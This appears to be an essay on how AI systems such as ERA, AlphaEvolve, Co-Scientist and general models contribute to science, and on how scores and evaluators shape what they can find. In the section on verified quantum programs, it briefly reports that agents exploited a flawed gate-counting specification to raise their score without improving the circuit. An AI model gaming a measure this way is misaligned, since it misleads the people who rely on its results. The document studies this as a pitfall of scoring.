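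The evaluator should also give partial credit, and its score has to agree with what scientists want. People can measure an evaluator's speed, cost and noise by running it, but whether its score matches what scientists want is harder to establish because that depends on what the result is for.

The table gives typical grades for five kinds of work, though each kind varies a lot.

| Kind of work | Speed | Cost per test | Noise | Partial credit | Agreement with the goal |
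|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical construction | Seconds or less | Very low | None | Usually | Very good |
| Formal proof | Seconds to minutes | Low | None | Little | Very good if the formal statement is right |
| Data-analysis method | Minutes to hours | Low to moderate | Some | Yes | Depends on the data and the measure |
| Simulated physical system | Seconds to days | Low to high | Usually little | Yes | Only as good as the simulation |
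| Laboratory experiment | Days to months | High | Often large | Often | Good, but results may not hold outside the laboratory |

Formal proofs can be scored reliably because a computer can check every step. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that DeepMind's agents wrote over six million lines of Lean in four weeks to prove security properties of the Signal Protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. Human experts still reviewed every specification. Lean can confirm that the code has a stated property, but people have to decide which properties make it secure.

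Researchers often have to choose between fast simulations and accurate ones. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria explain that in chemistry, simple rules for the forces between atoms are fast but imprecise, while quantum-mechanical methods are accurate but too slow for large jobs. Neural networks that learn from the accurate results can reduce this trade-off. But a search that uses such a network as its evaluator may favor candidates the network is wrong about.

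### Searching for software that fits data

A lot of scientific work is writing software to analyze or predict data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, later named Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), that searches for such programs. The user supplies data, a task description and a way to score the programs' quality. A language model then rewrites programs to raise the score.

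ERA keeps every program it has tried in a tree, with each new program attached to the one it came from. To choose which program to rewrite next, it calculates this value for each and takes the highest:

```
rank + √N / (P · (1 + v))
```

Here *rank* reflects how the program's score compares with the others, *P* is the number of programs, *v* is the program's number of visits and *N* is the total number of visits. Each program starts with one visit and gains another whenever the search adds a descendant. The second term is larger for programs the search has barely explored, so ERA can return to an old branch when the current one stops improving. Users can also add research ideas to the prompt, such as summaries of published methods.

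Aygün and colleagues guarded against overfitting by holding back some data for the final score. This approach makes many more questions suitable for program search, because scientists only have to do the slow experiments once, and a computer can then reuse the measurements to test thousands of programs.

One of their tasks comes from genetics. Laboratories measure which genes are active in individual cells, but differences in equipment and procedure can make cells of the same type look different. Software has to remove these batch effects without erasing real biological differences. ERA used one dataset to search for programs. The researchers then tested its programs on six other datasets, with over 1.7 million cells in total, using a public benchmark that combines 13 measures.

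The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. It combined two existing methods, one that corrects overall differences between laboratories and another that matches similar cells across them. ERA introduced this combination on its 429th attempt. The researchers ran searches from 87 starting ideas, and 40 of them produced a program that beat every method on the public leaderboard.

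ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations in 52 US states and territories. The benchmark has historically been a forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) makes by combining those of dozens of expert teams. Forecasts were scored on a measure that penalizes both errors and misplaced confidence, so lower is better. ERA's average was 26, and the CDC's combined forecast scored 29.

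This comparison may favor ERA. The expert teams submitted their forecasts week by week, while ERA made its forecasts afterward, using data available on May 1, 2025. If hospitals had corrected their figures by then, ERA had better data. Another 14 strategies beat the combined forecast, but over only three weekly forecasting dates.

The team also compared ERA with taking the best of 1,000 independent programs. They used five language models on two tasks, cell data and flu forecasting. ERA won nine of the ten comparisons, although two of the wins were smaller than the usual variation between runs. This is better evidence that the search loop helps than the $20 experiments on mathematical problems, in which simple sampling did about as well as evolution.

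Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictions from "genuine scientific discovery", which they say requires reasoning about theories and causes. ERA's forecasts could help a hospital plan its beds without explaining why infections rise. Still, the results extend well beyond mathematics and data centers, which supports the view that narrow systems can take over useful parts of many sciences before general AI.

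### How a measure can mislead

The genetics task also shows how hard it is to write a trustworthy score. One common type of score measures how thoroughly cells from different laboratories mix. *Omics data integration in computational biology* points out that a program could mix them perfectly by moving every cell to the same point, which would destroy all the biological information. If two laboratories studied entirely different cell types, good software should keep their cells apart, but it would then get a low mixing score.

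Silhouette scores, another popular choice, compare how close together the members of a group are with how far apart the groups are. They were designed to judge how well a program had sorted unlabeled data into groups. Biologists adapted them to judge single-cell integration, but *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* found them unreliable for that task. ERA's benchmark combines 13 measures, which makes it harder for a program to win by exploiting one of them. But a search that tries thousands of programs could still find a weakness that several measures share.

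### DNA, power grids and quantum circuits

AlphaEvolve has also improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, according to a May 2026 impact report by Novikov and colleagues. Scientists use the corrected sequences to detect variants, places where a person's DNA differs from a reference. AlphaEvolve's version led to 30% fewer detection errors. PacBio, which makes sequencing instruments, says the better data might help researchers find unknown mutations that cause disease, but the 30% figure doesn't measure that.

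Another project concerned power grids, whose operators have to choose how much each generator produces so that supply meets demand cheaply without overloading any lines. Solving the full equations takes a lot of computing, so Google trained a neural network to propose solutions. Only 14% of its proposals were feasible at first. AlphaEvolve helped raise this to over 88%, though the rest still need correcting. A computer can easily check feasibility by putting the proposed values into the equations, but a feasible solution may still be more expensive than necessary.

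AlphaEvolve also suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones optimized by conventional methods. The lower error let researchers run molecular simulations on Google's Willow quantum processor. In earth science, AlphaEvolve helped raise the accuracy of disaster-risk predictions by 5% across 20 categories, including floods and wildfires.

Google does not describe its methods for any of these results, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the earlier versions were or whether the tests used new data. All four projects improved a tool that scientists or engineers already had. People usually know what a better version of an existing tool would do, so an evaluator for one is much easier to write than an evaluator for a new hypothesis.

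### Proofs in place of tests

Most large quantum programs cannot be tested on a computer, because ordinary computers cannot simulate them and today's quantum processors are too small to run them. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) required a mathematical proof instead.

The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, wrote a specification in Lean for each problem. It states what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses, and leaves blanks for the program and the proofs. Teams of AI agents based on Gemini 4 filled in the blanks. A separate checker confirmed that the proofs were valid and that the agents had not changed the specification. A proof either passes or fails, but the resource count of the proven program gives the search a graded score.

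In four of the five problems, the cost was the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer's memory, multiplied by the number of T gates, an expensive type of operation:

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a function used to load data | Over 108 million | 370,000 | Over 290 times |
| Fusion fuel simulation | 5,420 trillion | 459 trillion | 11.8 times |
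| Light-sensitive molecule | 4,980 trillion | 606 trillion | 8.2 times |
| Drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 trillion | 0.437 trillion | 2.5 times |

On the fifth problem, searching a list with several queries at once, the agents reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57.

Lean guarantees how many resources the new programs need, but the size of each reduction also depends on how good the earlier program was. The arcsine comparison uses a method from 2018. For the enzyme, the team first updated the best published method with more recent techniques, which roughly halved the resources it needed. The reduction would have been about fivefold compared with the published figure.

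Most of the arcsine gain also came from ordinary testing. The agents first used a restricted set of operations that a normal computer can simulate in seconds, which alone reduced the resources required about 260 times. They then dropped the restriction and relied on Lean proofs, which reduced the resources by another 11%. Proof mattered much more for the three simulations, for which the researchers had no comparable test.

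The fusion result includes a substantial idea. The program simulates a fast helium nucleus moving through hydrogen fuel with 218 electrons. The number of steps it needs depends on an upper limit for how strongly the particles can interact, and the earlier program's limit allowed for physically impossible arrangements. The agents converted the electrons' momenta into positions on a grid. No more than two electrons can occupy the same grid point, so the new program could use a much lower limit. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates.

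Language models' opinions were useful here because a strict check followed them. Agents from different teams discussed unproven ideas in scheduled conferences. In the light-sensitive molecule problem, the largest single saving, 34%, began as one team's conference proposal, which another team refined and proved.

This project also had a misleading score in 2026. Some agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, another type of operation, and improved their score without improving the circuit. A proof checker can't catch this kind of mistake, because the specification itself is wrong. People and agents had to revise the specification.

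The specifications also limited what the agents could find. The enzyme specification fixed how the program represents the molecule, which ruled out the kind of change behind much of the recent progress by human researchers.

Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that Google's announcement mentions no independent evaluation. But Google published the specifications and proofs, so others can check them. The simulations still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will probably have.

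Formal proof clearly extends quick checking to problems that no computer can test by running a program. It works for quantum programs because they follow exact mathematical rules. Biologists rarely have a complete set of rules for a cell, so a proof about a model of the cell would not show whether the model is right. The agents also had much broader abilities than AlphaEvolve's loop, since they wrote proofs, kept notes and criticized each other's proposals. This somewhat supports the view that systems with broader abilities will automate more of science.

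### Adding research papers to the search

DeepEvolve lets a program search draw on scientific literature. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*. They designed it because they suspected that a shortage of good ideas held back searches outside mathematics. In each round, language models choose research questions, look for answers online and write a proposal. Another model turns the proposal into code and fixes errors, and the evaluator scores the result.

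DeepEvolve improved the starting program on all nine of its test problems, by between 0.39% and 666%. The problems included predicting the side effects of drugs, finding cell nuclei in images and forecasting the progress of Parkinson's disease. Each program could run for up to 30 minutes on one GPU.

The 666% gain is misleading, because the starting program was written to pack 26 circles and often failed when the test also included 27 to 32. The 0.39% gain was in predicting how mRNA vaccines break down, where many candidate programs exceeded the time limit. The percentages also depend on how the researchers defined the score. For the vaccine problem, the score was 1/(1 + error), so a 0.39% higher score means the error was about 1.3% lower.

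Comparing runs with and without literature research is more useful. On the drug problem, evolution alone raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797, while evolution with research raised it to 0.815. On circle packing, the scores were 2.735 without research and 2.981 with it. Two problems are too few to show how much research helps in general, but the results suggest that a search can benefit from ideas outside the model's memory.

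Program search that includes literature research still needs an evaluator. All nine problems came with a ready-made measure, often from a public competition. Liu and colleagues had no such measure for the originality of the new ideas, so they asked a language model, o3-mini, to rate it. Its favorable ratings are weak evidence because the same model had written the proposals.

### Judgments by models and laboratory tests

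Co-Scientist, the DeepMind system that proposes research hypotheses, depends much more on such judgments. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* describes a tournament that rates hypotheses with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Hypotheses compete, and a winner gains more points for beating a highly rated opponent. This quickly produces a graded score for almost any idea, but the score reflects a language model's judgment of how convincing the idea is.

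ERA provided a small test of these ideas. Its developers turned 12 Co-Scientist proposals for the cell-data problem into programs, and only one beat the public leaderboard. Of 55 programs that combined two existing methods, 29 beat it. This suggests that having a model assess ideas is a poor substitute for testing them on data, though the Co-Scientist proposals may have been more ambitious or harder to program rather than worse.

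Mathematics has a similar problem. Aletheia, another DeepMind system, uses one language model component to write a proof in ordinary language and another to look for mistakes. In December 2025, its developers tried it on 700 of Paul Erdős's open problems. Only 6.5% of its answers were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. Lean checks proofs much more reliably, but someone must first write the problem and the proof in its language.

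In biology, the final test of an idea is usually an experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that laboratory experiments supported some of Co-Scientist's suggestions, including existing drugs that might treat a type of leukemia. The system also proposed a mechanism by which bacteria exchange genes. Researchers had already discovered this mechanism but not yet published it, so the slow experiments were finished before the test began.

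The system also suggested that the cancer drug vorinostat might treat liver fibrosis, or liver scarring. In tests on small lab-grown pieces of liver tissue, the drug reduced one fibrosis-related change in the cells by 91%, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). But tissue in a dish lacks most of what affects a patient, including the rest of the body. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that results like these support only the limited claim that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that worked under particular laboratory conditions.

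Laboratory tests like these often take weeks, and clinical trials take years. Co-Scientist can still be useful to a laboratory, which needs only a few good suggestions to test. But a laboratory could not run the thousands of rounds of testing and revision that AlphaEvolve depends on. Robots could run more experiments in parallel, but they can't make cells grow much faster.

### Work without an agreed measure

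Some research tasks, such as choosing which problems to study, lack a trustworthy score even when time and money are no obstacle. Scientists disagree about which problems are worthwhile, and the value of a choice may become clear only decades later. Citation counts are available sooner, but they partly measure how fashionable a topic is.

Explanations are also difficult to score. In the sixteenth century, Copernicus's Sun-centered model predicted the positions of the planets about as well as the old Earth-centered one, so a search that rewarded only accurate predictions would have scored the two about equally. The new model's advantages, such as a single explanation for why planets sometimes appear to move backward, were partly a matter of judgment. Its greatest value came from later work that built on it.

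In economics, both kinds of task can occur in the same paper. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) applied a language-model workflow to the published data and code of 4,452 articles. In 496 of them, about 11%, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or greater accuracy. The workflow also flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

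This is better evidence of how often such methods help than a list of successes, because the researchers started from a large body of published work. But a computer can compare the speed and accuracy of two calculations much more easily than it can judge whether an economist asked an important question or correctly identified the cause of unemployment.

### How much faster research could become

Suppose AI reduces a share *s* of research time to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take one year now takes 1 − *s* years, so research becomes at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

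| Share of time that becomes instant | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.67 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The doctoral students in the Berkeley survey spent about 40% of their research time designing and testing solutions. If program search made all of that instant, their research would become at most 1.67 times as fast. The last 10% of the work matters a lot, because automating 99% instead of 90% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

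The formula assumes that the tasks happen one after another. If a biologist writes software while waiting for cells to grow, automating the programming may not finish the project any sooner. The formula also assumes that automation creates no new work. If AI saves 20% of the time but people spend half of the saved time building and checking the evaluator, the speed-up falls from 1.25 to 1.11.

However, better results from the automated part can reduce the work that remains. Suppose design takes 20% of a project's time and experiments take 50%. Making design instant would make the project 1.25 times faster. If the better designs also halve the number of experiments, the project takes 55% of its original time, which makes it 1.82 times faster.

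Researchers may also shift toward problems they can score. Suppose a laboratory completes one computational project and one experimental project a year, spending half its time on each. AI then removes 90% of the work from computational projects and 10% from experimental ones. If the laboratory still needs one of each, the pair takes half a year, so the laboratory's output doubles. If it gives up experiments, it can complete 20 computational projects a year, ten times its previous total.

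The tenfold figure weights every project equally, so it overstates the benefit if the extra computational projects are less useful than the experiments they replace. The speedup to science from such a shift therefore depends on whether easily scored work can replace other work. A mathematician can often switch to a problem that is easier to score, but a company with a promising drug still has to run the clinical trial.

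## Did narrow search get there before general models?

AlphaEvolve's discoveries date from 2025. In 2026, general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude made many more, mostly in mathematics and without an evolutionary loop. Narrow search therefore appears to have come first, although AlphaEvolve itself used a general model, so the order depends partly on how much that model contributed.

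### From millions of samples to thousands

Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with its predecessor:

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Small code model | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Testing one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
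| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, explanations, research papers |

FunSearch used its language model to generate plausible mutations and compensated for their low quality by generating many of them. A larger model may not have helped because the prompt contained so little information. AlphaEvolve's prompts describe the problem and the results so far, which a more capable model can use to make better suggestions.

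A search that needs fewer samples can also use slower tests. Suppose a project has 10,000 hours for testing. That allows 36 seconds each for a million candidates, or ten hours each for a thousand. A stronger model therefore lets the search handle more problems, including some whose candidates take fairly long to check. This makes it harder to separate the effect of fast checking from the effect of general ability.

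### Is AlphaEvolve narrow?

AlphaEvolve is narrow in what it can do. It needs a starting program and an evaluator, and it returns a better program. It can't judge whether the problem is worth solving or detect that the evaluator measures the wrong thing. Gemini could at least discuss such questions with a user, but AlphaEvolve doesn't use it for that.

AlphaEvolve is not narrow in terms of what it took to build. Google needed a model trained on an enormous range of text and code, which it developed as a general assistant. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve general-purpose, in contrast to AlphaTensor, which could only play its matrix multiplication game.

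The way AlphaEvolve was built probably matters more for forecasting. If program search improves whenever general models improve, it is unlikely to stay far ahead of them for long. But Drexler's point about translation systems, that a system can have broad knowledge without general competence, also applies to Gemini 2.0, so a discovery made using it could still come before general AI.

### What general models could do in May 2025

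METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released nine months before the FunSearch paper, and about two hours for OpenAI's o3, released a month before AlphaEvolve.

METR's tasks are mostly programming jobs that a computer can mark. AI is comparatively good at those, so the figures probably overstate the models' general ability. Even so, someone who failed half of all two-hour assignments could not hold many professional jobs. AlphaEvolve clearly made its discoveries while the general competence of AI was still limited.

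Google's scheduling rule had been running for over a year when the white paper came out in May 2025, so the search that found it must have ended by the spring of 2024. Gemini 2.0 did not exist yet, so the search must have used an earlier model.

General models working alone had produced few results in mathematics at that time. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that people had already published. On some of the problems AlphaEvolve worked on, though, its lead over general models was small. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same year, matched two of AlphaEvolve's bounds by independent sampling.

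### Discoveries without an evolutionary loop

The change came in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described how the company had tried an internal model on ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing their solutions. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which states that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof has already led to further work in both fields.

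In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about when one set of polynomial formulas can be reversed by another. Program search looks for objects like explicit counterexamples, which are hard to find but which a computer can check by algebra. In this case, a general model helped find one without an evolutionary system.

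OpenAI followed in August with ten results from Astra. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an observer who noted that two released models had since proved one of the ten in an ordinary chat window. They proved the existence of nonsofic groups, algebraic structures that nobody had been sure were possible. The later attempts had an advantage because people now knew which question was within reach. Similar knowledge had helped AlphaEvolve, which found much smaller Nikodym sets after researchers told it that such sets existed.

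The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that these models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research. But companies choose which results to announce, so a series of successes can't show how often the models fail.

### A fixed test on 68 open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, picked the conjectures from 652 unsolved problems. He required each to be important enough that a person's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

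Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help or internet access. Most open problems require proving a general statement, so AlphaEvolve's usual method of evolving an object and measuring it would not apply to them.

A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. One of the answers surprised the field. It concerns coloring the points of an infinite network so that no two linked points share a color. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that such a network could need infinitely many colors even if it is almost two-colorable, meaning that any *n* of its points can be colored with two colors after deleting a few links. The number of deletions allowed grows very slowly with *n*. Astra proved that three colors always suffice if that number grows slowly enough.

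Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five answers, at a cost of over $220,000. One of the additional answers settled a question from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The question is how small the largest member can be in a set of whole numbers where every selection of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. For a set of *n* numbers with largest member *N*, the aim is to reduce *N*/2ⁿ. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 8/16, or 0.5, while {3, 5, 6, 7} gives 7/16, or about 0.44.

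Erdős conjectured that this ratio can't get arbitrarily close to zero. The best construction before Astra's reached 0.22002. A program search could have tried to lower that figure one set at a time. Each improvement would have carried over to larger sets, because doubling every member of a set and adding the number 1 gives a larger set with the same ratio. For example, {3, 5, 6, 7}, with ratio 7/16, becomes {1, 6, 10, 12, 14}, with ratio 14/32. But no finite list of records could refute the conjecture. Astra refuted it by proving that there are sets with ratios below any given positive number.

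Astra was an ordinary agent that could write files, run programs and delegate parts of the task to copies of itself. It could easily test draft proofs in Lean, but it had no graded score and no stored population of candidates. The extra tools may not have mattered much, since agents with similar tools did no better than a basic agent on another collection of open conjectures.

Two solutions cost roughly $20,000, so the expected cost of each was about $10,000. The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. The unit-distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch, which ran the test, concluded on September 1 that such breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon".

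Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. This count includes work by anyone, with no fixed budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's score of two. But all 68 were open in August, and many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and kept the results it considered significant, which form 372 groups of related papers, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

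An average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, nearly all the results came from one agent given one instruction, though some took several attempts. FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples to find its best cap set. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one of these agents reasons for hours while a FunSearch sample was a few lines of code. Even so, the newer results involved very little search outside the model itself.

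Some problems still took a huge search. OpenAI says about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on its September solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That is about 100 years of work for a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* also lists October results that did not follow the standard procedure, including one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

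OpenAI corrected some of the manuscripts and withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

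A Lean proof also doesn't necessarily verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

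Many of the papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those solved and could not understand the paper. A bound from AlphaEvolve comes with an object that anyone can inspect, whereas a long, unreadable proof may be correct but teach mathematicians little until someone works through it.

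The manuscripts matter for the order of automation because FunSearch's developers had considered proofs out of reach, since a half-finished proof has no informative score. The general model apparently needed no external score. Its training and its own judgment of which approaches looked promising may have guided it instead.

OpenAI's model may even have chosen some of the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model helped formulate the problems, which people had always done for AlphaEvolve.

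### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on November 20, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Within about a day, the organization that develops Lean and the group behind its mathematical library certified the proof. They used several independent checkers and confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

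Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's steps relies on calculus and can't be used with whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced that step with a series of transformations and that Claude determined how many the series needed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

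A person therefore still chose the approach, as people did for AlphaEvolve, but Claude did much more of the mathematics than AlphaEvolve had. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Georgiev and colleagues had thought AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Whether Claude had such an insight will be clearer once mathematicians have studied the proof. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, found that OpenAI's earlier result on the zeta function combined mostly familiar ideas in a way nobody had managed before. His first impression was that the new proof is completely different.

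### Research without a fixed question

Success in mathematics did not mean that general models could do every kind of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

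Two case studies can't establish how often agents fail, and both models are older than the one behind the October manuscripts. But the failure is informative because the engineering went well. An Erdős conjecture is stated precisely, and any valid proof settles it. In these studies, the agents also had to decide which experiments would answer the question and what the results meant, and no program could check those decisions.

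Some mathematics is closer to this than to the Erdős test. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the crucial intermediate statements than to prove them. Their test measures only how well a model solves a problem someone else has stated.

### What the order of events favors

Specialized and program-search systems did come before general models, but their lead was short and mostly limited to constructions and algorithms. FunSearch's cap set result appeared about two and a half years before the unit-distance disproof, and AlphaEvolve appeared about one year before it. Both program-search systems also relied on language models, AlphaEvolve more than FunSearch. The best evidence for the science-first reading would have been a long period in which specialized systems made discoveries in one science after another while general models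 made none.

The history only partly fits the general-ability reading, which would be best supported by almost no discoveries until general models became strong, then rapid progress in many sciences at once. AlphaTensor and FunSearch made discoveries before general models became strong. Rapid progress did follow a large rise in general ability. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about eight times o3's. But most of the discoveries since then have been in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with no comparable progress in biology or economics so far.

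If the order depends on how easily answers can be checked, any sufficiently good method should succeed first where a computer can confirm the answer and later in open-ended research. This matches what happened more closely than either alternative. Program search succeeded on objects that a computer can measure, general models then succeeded on statements that Lean can check, and the agents in the machine learning studies failed where no such check existed.

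The match is imperfect, because more than half of OpenAI's main results had no Lean proof, and experts may need months to check a long proof written in ordinary language. Plausibly, the model learned to reason on problems that computers can mark and then applied this skill to others. If so, checking matters mostly during training, and the skill might carry over to work that is hard to check. The more it carries over, the less anyone can predict from how hard a task is to check now.

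None of the general models was generally competent by late 2026, at least if general competence includes loosely specified work. So AI was automating part of mathematics before it became generally competent, whether the credit goes to narrow search or to general models. The dates are evidence, though, against the expectation that narrow search would keep automating it alone.

### Could automated AI research shorten the gap?

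AI research is a science with many easily measured scores, such as training time and benchmark accuracy. If AI gets good at improving those scores, generally competent AI may arrive sooner, which would shorten any period in which AI can do science but not most other work.

Program search has contributed only a little to this so far. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time would shorten a 90-day training run by less than a day. General models are doing more. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and leading it may not mean doing the hardest part. Anthropic was also reporting on itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

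If the 26% were a share of research time, and Claude's part became instant, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Suppose general competence would take ten more years of research at the present pace, and this speedup begins after two years. General competence would then arrive after about eight years instead of ten. If AI instead doubled the pace of research after two years, general competence would arrive after six.

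The real effect could be smaller. Many ideas in AI need large training runs to test, and automated researchers would have to wait for those as people do. Agents with higher benchmark scores may also still lack the abilities that were missing in Kirgis and colleagues' studies, because researchers have no easy and reliable way to score good judgment. If automated research mostly improves what researchers can already measure, AI could get much better at mathematics and programming while general competence takes nearly as long as before.
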